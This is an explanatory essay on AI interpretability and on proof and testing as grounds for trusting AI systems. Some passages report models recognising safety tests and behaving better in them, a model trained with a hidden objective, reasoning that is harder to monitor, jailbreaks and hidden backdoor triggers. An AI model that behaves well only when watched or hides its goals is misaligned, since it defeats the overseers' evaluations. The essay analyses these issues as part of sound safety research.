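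People understand all the principles of Deep Blue, the chess computer that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, because programmers wrote them. But Deep Blue could only play chess, so it is weak evidence that a general intelligence could be understood as fully. Its programmers could not have predicted its moves without running it, or they could have beaten Kasparov themselves. They did know what it was searching for and how it judged a position, and Yudkowsky's institute wants builders to know at least that much about a machine smarter than people.

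The two sides disagree less than they seem to. Yudkowsky and Soares concede that a language model may have no short and complete description, which is close to Wolfram's view of trained networks. They differ over whether anyone could build a machine that is both highly capable and understandable, and no one has yet built a general intelligence that settles the question. Wolfram thinks such a machine is unlikely, while Yudkowsky and Soares think it is possible and want people to stop building highly capable machines that aren't understandable in the meantime.

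### Reading neurons one at a time

In November 2026 several researchers argued that trained networks are much easier to understand than the field had believed. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata reexamines the evidence for superposition, some of which he helped discover. In 2019 he and Chris Olah saw a feature for cars in an image network that appeared to spread into a set of neurons for dogs. They thought the network was storing the car feature there for later neurons to use. Cammarata now says no later neuron uses that combination.

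He also retrained the old image network with ordinary improvements to its design, keeping its size and training data the same. Almost none of the neurons in the original's last layer had been easy to interpret, but 99 to 100 per cent were in the new version. In the language model Qwen3-32B, he and his colleagues counted each neuron's positive and negative outputs separately and estimated that about 90 per cent had one main function, 7 per cent had two related functions and 2 to 4 per cent remained unexplained.

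Cammarata works for Goodfire, an interpretability company. He calls his conclusion a working hypothesis and says the percentages depend on how many of a neuron's weaker responses are counted. But Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, reached a similar result at Anthropic by looking at what neurons add to a model's output. For example, one neuron in Llama makes the word "John" more likely in two seemingly unrelated contexts, the author of the fourth Gospel and a password-cracking program called John the Ripper. In the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1 per cent of the time or less.

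If this holds up, researchers may not need the 30 million substitute features, and one of the main obstacles to reading large models will be smaller than they thought. The difficulty Hanson raised would remain, because Qwen3-32B has more than a million neurons, and describing what each one does is still far from explaining how they combine. Shone and Dunlap found that making a model get a single fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, although most of those neurons represent something related to the fact. Biologists have similarly mapped the fruit fly's neurons and sorted them into types, but have not been able to make a copy walk.

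### Whether full understanding is worth pursuing

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made the best-known case for interpretability in an April 2025 essay, "The Urgency of Interpretability". He expected extremely capable AI as early as 2026 or 2027, and described a race between AI's growing capability and people's ability to look inside it. By 2027, he wanted something like a brain scan for models that would reliably detect most of their problems. velocityeleven's *Tracing Thought in Language Models* quotes his remark that people's lack of understanding of AI is "essentially unprecedented in the history of technology". This is an overstatement, since people brewed beer and built steam engines before they understood how either worked. But AI, unlike those technologies, may be able to work around the restrictions its makers impose.

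Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, and Laura Hiscott made the opposite case a month later in "The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability". They argued that a model can take up a terabyte, and nobody should expect to squeeze it into an explanation short enough for a person to grasp. Scientists study weather and brains mainly through large-scale patterns, because tracing every part is hopeless, and Hendrycks and Hiscott thought AI researchers should do likewise. They also complained that years of work on interpretability had produced very little that anyone could use. They preferred a top-down approach that finds and adjusts patterns of activity across a whole network. (Hendrycks had helped to develop it.)

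An earlier study of Chinchilla supports them. In 2023, Tom Lieberum and colleagues at DeepMind examined how the model answers multiple-choice questions and found the parts that pick out the letter of the right option. Their explanation of how those parts work was fairly good when the options were labelled A to D, but only partial when the labels were random letters.

Google DeepMind's own interpretability team came to accept some of this criticism. In March 2025 it reported that sparse autoencoders were worse at detecting harmful requests than a linear probe, a much simpler tool based on a single direction in the model's numbers. Nanda, who leads the team, and seven colleagues announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) that they had turned from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems they could solve directly, using experiments to check their progress. The change carries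 some weight because Nanda had reverse-engineered the modular addition network himself. Nanda's *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (2025) cites Anthropic's work on whether Claude Sonnet recognises that it is being tested, in which simple steering worked better than more complex methods.

Anthropic's team followed a year later. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that the team's main aim used to be to fully understand how neural networks work, but that over the past year it has moved towards research likely to help with safety within about eighteen months. One of his reasons is that developers have been able to catch many problems by reading a model's written reasoning, but Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing its reasoning down. OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is also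 harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

Hendrycks and Hiscott were largely right about full reverse-engineering, at least for now, since two of the leading teams no longer make it their main goal. Amodei was right that interpretability is needed, because as models do more of their reasoning without writing it out, people who read only the output will miss more of it. Partial tools for looking inside models will then become more valuable, even if no one ever finds a complete explanation.

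### Decisions about real models

Partial explanations have already affected how developers judge and monitor their models. Before releasing Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025, Anthropic suspected that the model behaved well in safety tests partly because it recognised them as tests. Researchers found directions inside the model that represented being tested, and when they steered against those directions, the model misbehaved somewhat more often. Anthropic still released it, but could better judge how far to trust the test scores than it could have from the scores alone.

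János Kramár and colleagues at Google reported in January 2026 that their work on probes had contributed to misuse monitors in public versions of Gemini. Building a probe requires very little mechanistic understanding. Developers collect examples of harmful and harmless requests, find a direction in the model's internal activations that separates them, and monitor that direction. They do not have to know how the model computes it or how later layers use it.

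In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), Shone and Dunlap tried to use individual neurons to detect harmful text. The neurons were readable and did better than a keyword search, but they usually did worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples, which people can use without understanding how they work.

The neurons were more useful for finding out whether a model had lost knowledge or was only being stopped from using it, which developers could not tell from its behaviour. Developers sometimes train a model to "unlearn" hazardous knowledge, such as how to carry out a cyberattack, and then check that it fails an exam on the subject. A model can fail in either case. Shone and Dunlap looked inside public models that had been through such training and concluded that most of the methods they tested appeared to hide the knowledge instead of removing it. This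 matters to a developer deciding whether to publish a model's parameters, because other people might find a way to bring the knowledge back.

Looking inside a model can also help people find a problem they have not been told about. In an experiment that Anthropic published in March 2025, researchers trained a model to pursue a hidden objective, and four teams tried to discover it. The three teams with access to the model's parameters and training data succeeded, some with the help of sparse autoencoders. The fourth team, which could only talk to the model, failed. Because the training data also revealed the objective, the experiment does not show how much of the teams' success came from interpretability.

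Lindsey's team now devotes much of its effort to real cases, including the cybersecurity exercises in which Claude affected real systems. It wants to know what the model represented about its situation when it acted, such as whether the systems were simulations. One tool for this is the Jacobian lens, which estimates how a small change at a given layer would affect the model's later output, and uses the estimate to list the words that the layer's activity favours. For the question about Dallas, it might list "Texas" even though the model never writes the word. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe a version that detects such intermediate steps more reliably.

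These tools are best at showing what a model represents at a given moment. Lindsey also wants to predict how training will change a model, which is much harder. He writes that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", because efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Nanda and colleagues could predict exactly what their network would do with a sum that was not in its training data, but researchers still have to train a large model and test it to find out how it will behave.

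## Proof and testing as grounds for trusting an AI system

If nobody can fully explain a large model, people who want to use one for dangerous work need some other reason to trust it. They could demand a mathematical proof that its effects will stay within acceptable limits. Or they could accept a good record in tests, as doctors do with drugs whose mechanism they don't know. Testing a 16-input sorting network on all 65,536 possible lists of zeros and ones proves that it sorts correctly, but nobody can list every situation that an AI system will encounter.

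### A world model, a specification and a verifier

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) argue for proof in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*. They define a *guaranteed safe* system as one that comes with a world model, a safety specification and a verifier. The world model describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings and how uncertain people are about those effects. The specification states which effects are acceptable. The verifier produces a certificate, which other people can check, that the system meets the specification if the world model is right. The certificate may prove that no violation can happen or put an upper limit on the probability of one.

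Dalrymple and colleagues point out that about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within ten years, and that a deeper theory of engineering later cut the failure rate to less than 0.4 per cent a decade. That theory described the bridges, whereas guaranteed safe AI mostly needs a theory of the AI's surroundings. Its guarantee can hold even if nobody can interpret the AI.

### A proof about two neurons

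Suppose a small network controls the heater in a tank of water that should be at 50°C. Its input $x$ is the number of degrees by which the water falls short, from 0 to 10. It has two neurons, $h_1$ and $h_2$, and its output $y$ is the heater's power in kilowatts:

$$h_1 = \max(0, x), \qquad h_2 = \max(0, x-4), \qquad y = 0.5h_1 - 0.4h_2.$$

The wiring can safely carry 3 kilowatts, so the owner wants a proof that $y$ never exceeds 3. Testing a few temperatures would not prove this, because there are infinitely many others in between.

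The quickest method is to work out the range of each neuron's output separately. $h_1$ lies between 0 and 10, and $h_2$ between 0 and 6, so $y$ cannot be more than $0.5 \times 10 - 0.4 \times 0 = 5$. This bound is correct but too loose to help, because $h_1$ is never 10 when $h_2$ is 0. A better method splits the inputs at 4, where the second neuron switches on.

| Degrees below target | $h_1$ | $h_2$ | Power $y$ | Range of $y$ |
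|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 4 | $x$ | 0 | $0.5x$ | 0 to 2 |
| 4 to 10 | $x$ | $x-4$ | $0.1x + 1.6$ | 2 to 2.6 |

In each row the power follows a straight line, so its highest value is at one end. The heater therefore draws at most 2.6 kilowatts for any input from 0 to 10. The proof uses the network's weights but doesn't require anyone to know why training produced them.

Splitting soon requires a lot of computation. Each neuron can be on or off, so a network with 300 neurons has up to $2^{300}$ combinations to check, more than there are atoms in the observable universe. Verification programs for bigger networks save work by splitting only where the quick bound is too loose.

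### From the heater to the water

Showing that the water stays at a safe temperature requires a world model, not just a limit on the heater's power. Suppose the tank holds 50 litres of evenly mixed water and loses no heat, and the network sets the power once a minute. One kilowatt supplies 60 kilojoules a minute, and warming the water by one degree takes 210 kilojoules, so each kilowatt warms it by 60/210, or about 0.286 degrees, a minute.

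If the water is $x$ degrees below the target and $x is at most 4$, the network supplies $0.5x$ kilowatts and the water warms by $0.143x$ degrees, which is too little to pass the target. If the water is more than 4 degrees below, it warms by at most $0.286 \times 2.6 = 0.74$ degrees, which is also too little. The same reasoning applies in every later minute, so water that starts between 40 and 50 degrees never gets hotter than 50.

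Suppose a leak has left only 2 litres in the tank. When the water is at 46 degrees, the network runs the heater at 2 kilowatts, and a minute later the water is at 60 degrees, hot enough to scald. The bound on the heater's power and the proof are both still correct, but the proof assumes that the tank holds 50 litres.

The owner could replace the two neurons with a network of a billion and still not need to analyse it. A small program between the network and the heater could pass on a request for $y$ kilowatts only if $0.286y$ is no more than $x$, and otherwise switch the heater off. The water in a full tank would then stay at or below 50 degrees whatever the network requested, and the owner would have to verify only the small program. But that program also relies on the tank holding 50 litres. A proof can therefore make it unnecessary to explain the AI's reasoning, but only if the proof describes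 the world the AI acts on correctly.

### Whether anyone can write the model and the specification

Dalrymple and colleagues argue that a model can include its own uncertainty, in reply to the objection that the world is too complicated to model accurately. If the chance of the model being wrong is at most $\varepsilon$ at each step, a plan proved safe in the model for $n$ steps will be safe in reality with probability at least $(1-\varepsilon)^n$. This guarantee weakens quickly as the number of steps grows. With a step every minute and a one in 10,000 chance of error at each, the guaranteed probability of a safe week is only 36 per cent.

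Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that an AI would need to predict the world well to carry out a dangerous plan, so an accurate enough model must be possible. But this shows only that the AI might have such a model, while people need one they can check. They doubt that a model of human behaviour could be both interpretable and highly accurate, since a model that accurate would amount to a general intelligence. They suggest modelling people as able to do anything within a certain range and proving safety across the whole range. This is sound, but a wide range makes many useful guarantees impossible. For example, nobody can prove that a moving car will never hit a pedestrian if pedestrians in the model can step out a metre in front of it.

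Their most persuasive reply is that every safety method relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model makes those assumptions explicit. For example, an engineer who sees that the heater's model assumes 50 litres of water knows to fit a water-level sensor.

The specification may be harder to write than the model. Engineers routinely specify that a robot must not collide with anything, but "never give harmful advice" is much harder to specify, because whether advice harms someone depends on many facts about that person's life, and people disagree about what counts as harm. Dalrymple and colleagues consider requiring instead that an AI never give advice it believes to be harmful. To verify that, people would need a reliable way to read the AI's beliefs, which would take some of the mechanistic understanding that the method was supposed to make unnecessary.

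### Britain's Safeguarded AI programme

Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has run a programme based on these ideas since mid-2024, at first under Dalrymple. He wanted to show that AI could do useful work under mathematical guarantees in areas such as energy grids and clinical trials. He hoped this would build agreement that developers should deploy powerful AI only behind a "gatekeeper", which would play the same role for a general system as the small program does for the water heater.

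In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple says he stopped an £18 million competition to develop specialised machine learning just before applications closed, because every leading model of the previous year had been more capable than he expected. He thought most of what the competition would have funded would soon arrive anyway. The agency later dropped a planned second round of trials in physical systems. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* explains that the trials had relied on the hypothesis that developers might not make high-risk AI openly available, which proved false.

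Nora Ammann then took over as director. She writes in *Safeguarded AI*, the revised plan of May 2026, that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. The £59 million programme, which ends in late 2027, now focuses on tools that help AI agents write proofs, and applies them first to cybersecurity. ARIA is spending £22 million on eight cybersecurity projects, ranging from containing AI agents to protecting code on millions of Android devices.

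Ammann has good reason to start with software. In HACMS, an earlier American programme, software components with mathematical proofs of correctness withstood sustained attack on real systems, including a helicopter. The work of proving correctness grew too fast as systems got bigger, but AI may remove that difficulty. ARIA still wants testing as well as proof. Teams that apply for funding must state their assumptions and the attacks they expect, and a separate team then tries to break what they build.

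The programme has also shifted its main focus from guaranteeing the effects of AI systems on the world, as planned in 2024, to guaranteeing software that AI systems write. People can trust a verified program without trusting the AI that wrote it, but they learn little about what that AI will do when it gives advice or browses the web.

### What cheaper proofs change

Writing proofs became much easier in 2026. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) describes the first complete computer-checked proof of the classification of finite simple groups, which lists the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. About 100 mathematicians had written the original proof in more than 500 articles, totaling about 15,000 pages. Axiom Math's staff directed dozens of AI agents for 24 days, and the agents produced 43.1 million lines in Lean, a language for proofs that a computer can check. They had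 to resolve 34 noteworthy problems in the published work. Cureton, Ilin and colleagues report in *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean* that the solution to one of these took a different route from the published argument. Nine days later the company released *The Stacks Project, formalized in Lean*, a checked version of a 7,500-page reference on algebraic geometry.

People can trust the result without reading all 43.1 million lines, because Lean's kernel, the part that checks proofs, applies the same rules to every step, however an agent found it. The kernel may have bugs, and Lean has had at least one, but people can examine the kernel much more easily than the proofs.

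Anyone relying on a machine-checked proof still has to read the theorem. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog by mathematicians who use the proof checker Lean, illustrates this with Fermat's Last Theorem, which states that $a^n + b^n$ never equals $c^n$ for positive whole numbers if $n$ is 3 or more. A short Lean version looks right, but Lean counts zero as a natural number, so the statement is false when $a$, $b$ and $c$ are all zero. Nobody could prove that version, so the mistake would be noticed. A statement that is accidentally too easy is more dangerous, because an AI can prove it and the checker will accept the proof. In October 2026 OpenAI released 290 mathematical results with Lean code, and in about 38 of them the code did not state the paper's main theorem (OpenAI had not claimed that it did).

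Axiom's theorem depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and the Xena post says its writer had met nobody who claimed to have checked all the important ones carefully. The best evidence that the definitions are right is that Axiom proved the theorem. If the agents had defined one of the groups wrongly, the real group would probably have been missing from the list, and the theorem would have been false. This check works because mathematicians already believed the theorem. A definition of harm has no such check, since an AI could satisfy a bad definition as easily as a good one, or more easily.

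Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) agree in *How to Formalize All of Mathematics* that AI has become "remarkably good at proving theorems", but they worry that a rush to formalise everything could do lasting damage. The same caution applies to proofs of safety. An AI could now write the water heater's proof very quickly, but somebody still has to think of the leak. Ammann writes that as proofs get bigger, trust rests increasingly on the specifications and assumptions, which people have to audit carefully. Producing proofs quickly therefore helps most with software and mathematics, where people can state exactly what they want, and much less with physical and social effects.

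### Treatments that work for unknown reasons

In 2019 the philosopher Alex John London argued that, in medicine, careful testing is often a better reason for trust than an explanation. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century before anyone knew how it worked, and for half a century they have used lithium to stabilise mood without being certain why it works.

London also gives cases in which a plausible theory hurt patients. Surgeons long preferred to remove as much tissue as possible from women with breast cancer because they believed this would stop the cancer coming back. Clinical trials showed they were wrong. In another trial, people at high risk of lung cancer who took large doses of beta-carotene and a form of vitamin A developed more cancer and died at a higher rate than those who did not. London concludes that choosing a simpler but less accurate AI system just because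 people can understand it may lead to deaths.

London's argument does not support trusting a system just because it is accurate on average. He discusses a network that predicted which pneumonia patients would die and rated those with asthma as lower risk than the general population. This was accurate, because hospitals sent asthma patients straight to intensive care, which saved many of them. But a doctor who used the prediction to decide who needed intensive care could have killed people. London proposes approving each system only for a specific task, testing it against current practice in trials, and checking it again as conditions change. The example also gives his opponents some support, because doctors could avoid the mistake only if somebody had found out how the network treated asthma.

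Some philosophers reply that a less accurate system could still be better for patients if doctors understand its answers and act on them properly. That is plausible, and a trial could settle it by comparing outcomes for patients whose doctors use each system. Blackman reviewed the medical debate in 2025 and found a compelling case against unexplained systems that act autonomously, but not against all unexplained medical AI.

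The comparison with drugs is weaker for AI systems that change often or can recognise when they are being tested. Aspirin made next year will be chemically the same as the aspirin used in the trial, and being in a trial does not change how it works.

### Reliability without following every step

Durán and Formanek (2018), in *Grounds for trust*, developed a more general theory for computer simulations, called *computational reliabilism*. A large simulation has far too many steps for a person to check, but they argue that researchers may still believe its results if it is reliable, meaning that it gives trustworthy results most of the time. In an example they borrow from the philosopher Alvin Goldman, a good espresso makes another good one likely if it came from a reliable machine, but not if a bad machine made it by luck.

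Evidence that a program is reliable can come from checking that it solves its equations correctly and that its results match observations. It can also come from agreement between models that work differently, from the record of earlier successes and failures, and from expert judgement. Durán and Formanek require researchers to justify these methods too, but admit they cannot say where the chain of justification ends.

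Durán and Jongsma extended the theory to medical AI in 2021. *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* (2026) explains that, on this view, people do not need to understand how a black box works inside to establish that it is reliable. Durán's chapter *Beyond transparency* (2025) argues that the justification comes from methods, measurements and expertise outside the algorithm.

There are fewer grounds for trusting language models than for trusting simulations. Physicists who simulated fluids with lattice gases could check their programs against equations. Nobody has equations for good legal advice, so a language model's developers have to rely mainly on its track record and on checking its answers against the world. Agreement between language models is also weaker evidence, because they learn from much of the same text and may share mistakes.

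*A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making* (2025) considers what should happen when a doctor and an AI system disagree. Reliabilism suggests following whichever is more reliable, but the paper argues that this cannot yet settle the disagreement. It would at least require knowing how reliable each is with similar patients.

### What 3,000 clean trials show

Statistics can put a number on a good record. If a system fails with probability $p$ in each independent trial, its chance of passing $n$ trials without a failure is $(1-p)^n$. To find the highest failure rate that still gives it a 5 per cent chance of a clean record, solve

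$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \qquad \text{so} \qquad p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

After 3,000 trials with no failures, a tester can be 95 per cent confident that the failure rate is below 0.1 per cent, because a system with a higher rate would have had less than a 5 per cent chance of passing every trial.

Testing takes no knowledge of how the system works, but showing that failures are rare enough can take many trials. If people use a model a million times a day, a failure rate of 0.1 per cent means 1,000 failures a day. To bound the rate at one in a million with 95 per cent confidence, the tester needs three million trials without a failure. For a car that has driven a million miles safely, the same bound is three failures per million miles. Dalrymple and colleagues are slightly too generous when they write that such a car probably fails less than once in a million miles,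 because a car that failed exactly that often would still have a 37 per cent chance of driving a million miles without a failure.

A developer who finds a failure and retrains the model also has to restart the count, because the old trials no longer strictly apply to the new model. The trials must be independent as well. If a tester writes 100 questions and rewords each one 30 times, the 3,000 results may provide little more information than 100 would, and 100 trials without a failure give an upper bound of only 3 per cent on the failure rate.

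Some understanding of a system can reduce the number of trials needed to test it. Suppose each of two monitors misses one attack in 1,000. If their misses are independent, both will miss one attack in a million. But if the second monitor also misses one in ten of the attacks that the first misses, both will miss one in 10,000. Someone who knows why each monitor fails may be able to tell which rate is closer to the true one without running millions of trials.

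### When the conditions change or the system recognises the test

The bound applies only to cases like those in the test. Suppose a model fails on 5 per cent of requests in a rare language and on no others, and that this language makes up 1 per cent of the test. The overall failure rate is 0.05 per cent, so the model has a 22 per cent chance of passing all 3,000 trials. If the model then becomes popular among speakers of that language, and 40 per cent of requests are in it, the same model's failure rate rises to 2 per cent, twenty times the bound.

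Using a system can change the conditions it was tested under. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of drivers who become more aggressive around self-driving cars once they are used to them. Attackers are a harder problem, because they choose the cases most likely to cause a failure. OpenAI and outside experts tested ChatGPT for months, yet users got around its safeguards within a day of its release. Someone could even use cryptography to hide a trigger in a model so that it is very hard to find by testing.

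If a system can tell that it is being tested, even a perfect record may show very little. Suppose it recognises a fraction $d$ of the trials and always behaves well in those. Only the remaining $n(1-d)$ trials are informative, so the bound on its failure rate in ordinary use becomes

$$p \approx \frac{3}{n(1-d)}.$$

If the system recognises 99 per cent of 3,000 trials as tests, only the other 30 count, and the upper bound on its failure rate rises from 0.1 to 10 per cent. If it recognises all of them, there is no bound, and adding more trials does not help. Test scores do not show $d$, the share of trials the system recognises, which is one reason why Anthropic looked inside Claude Sonnet 4.5 for signs that it recognised its safety tests. A proof that covers every input avoids this problem. The small program that limits the water heater works the same way whether or not the network detects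 that it is being tested.
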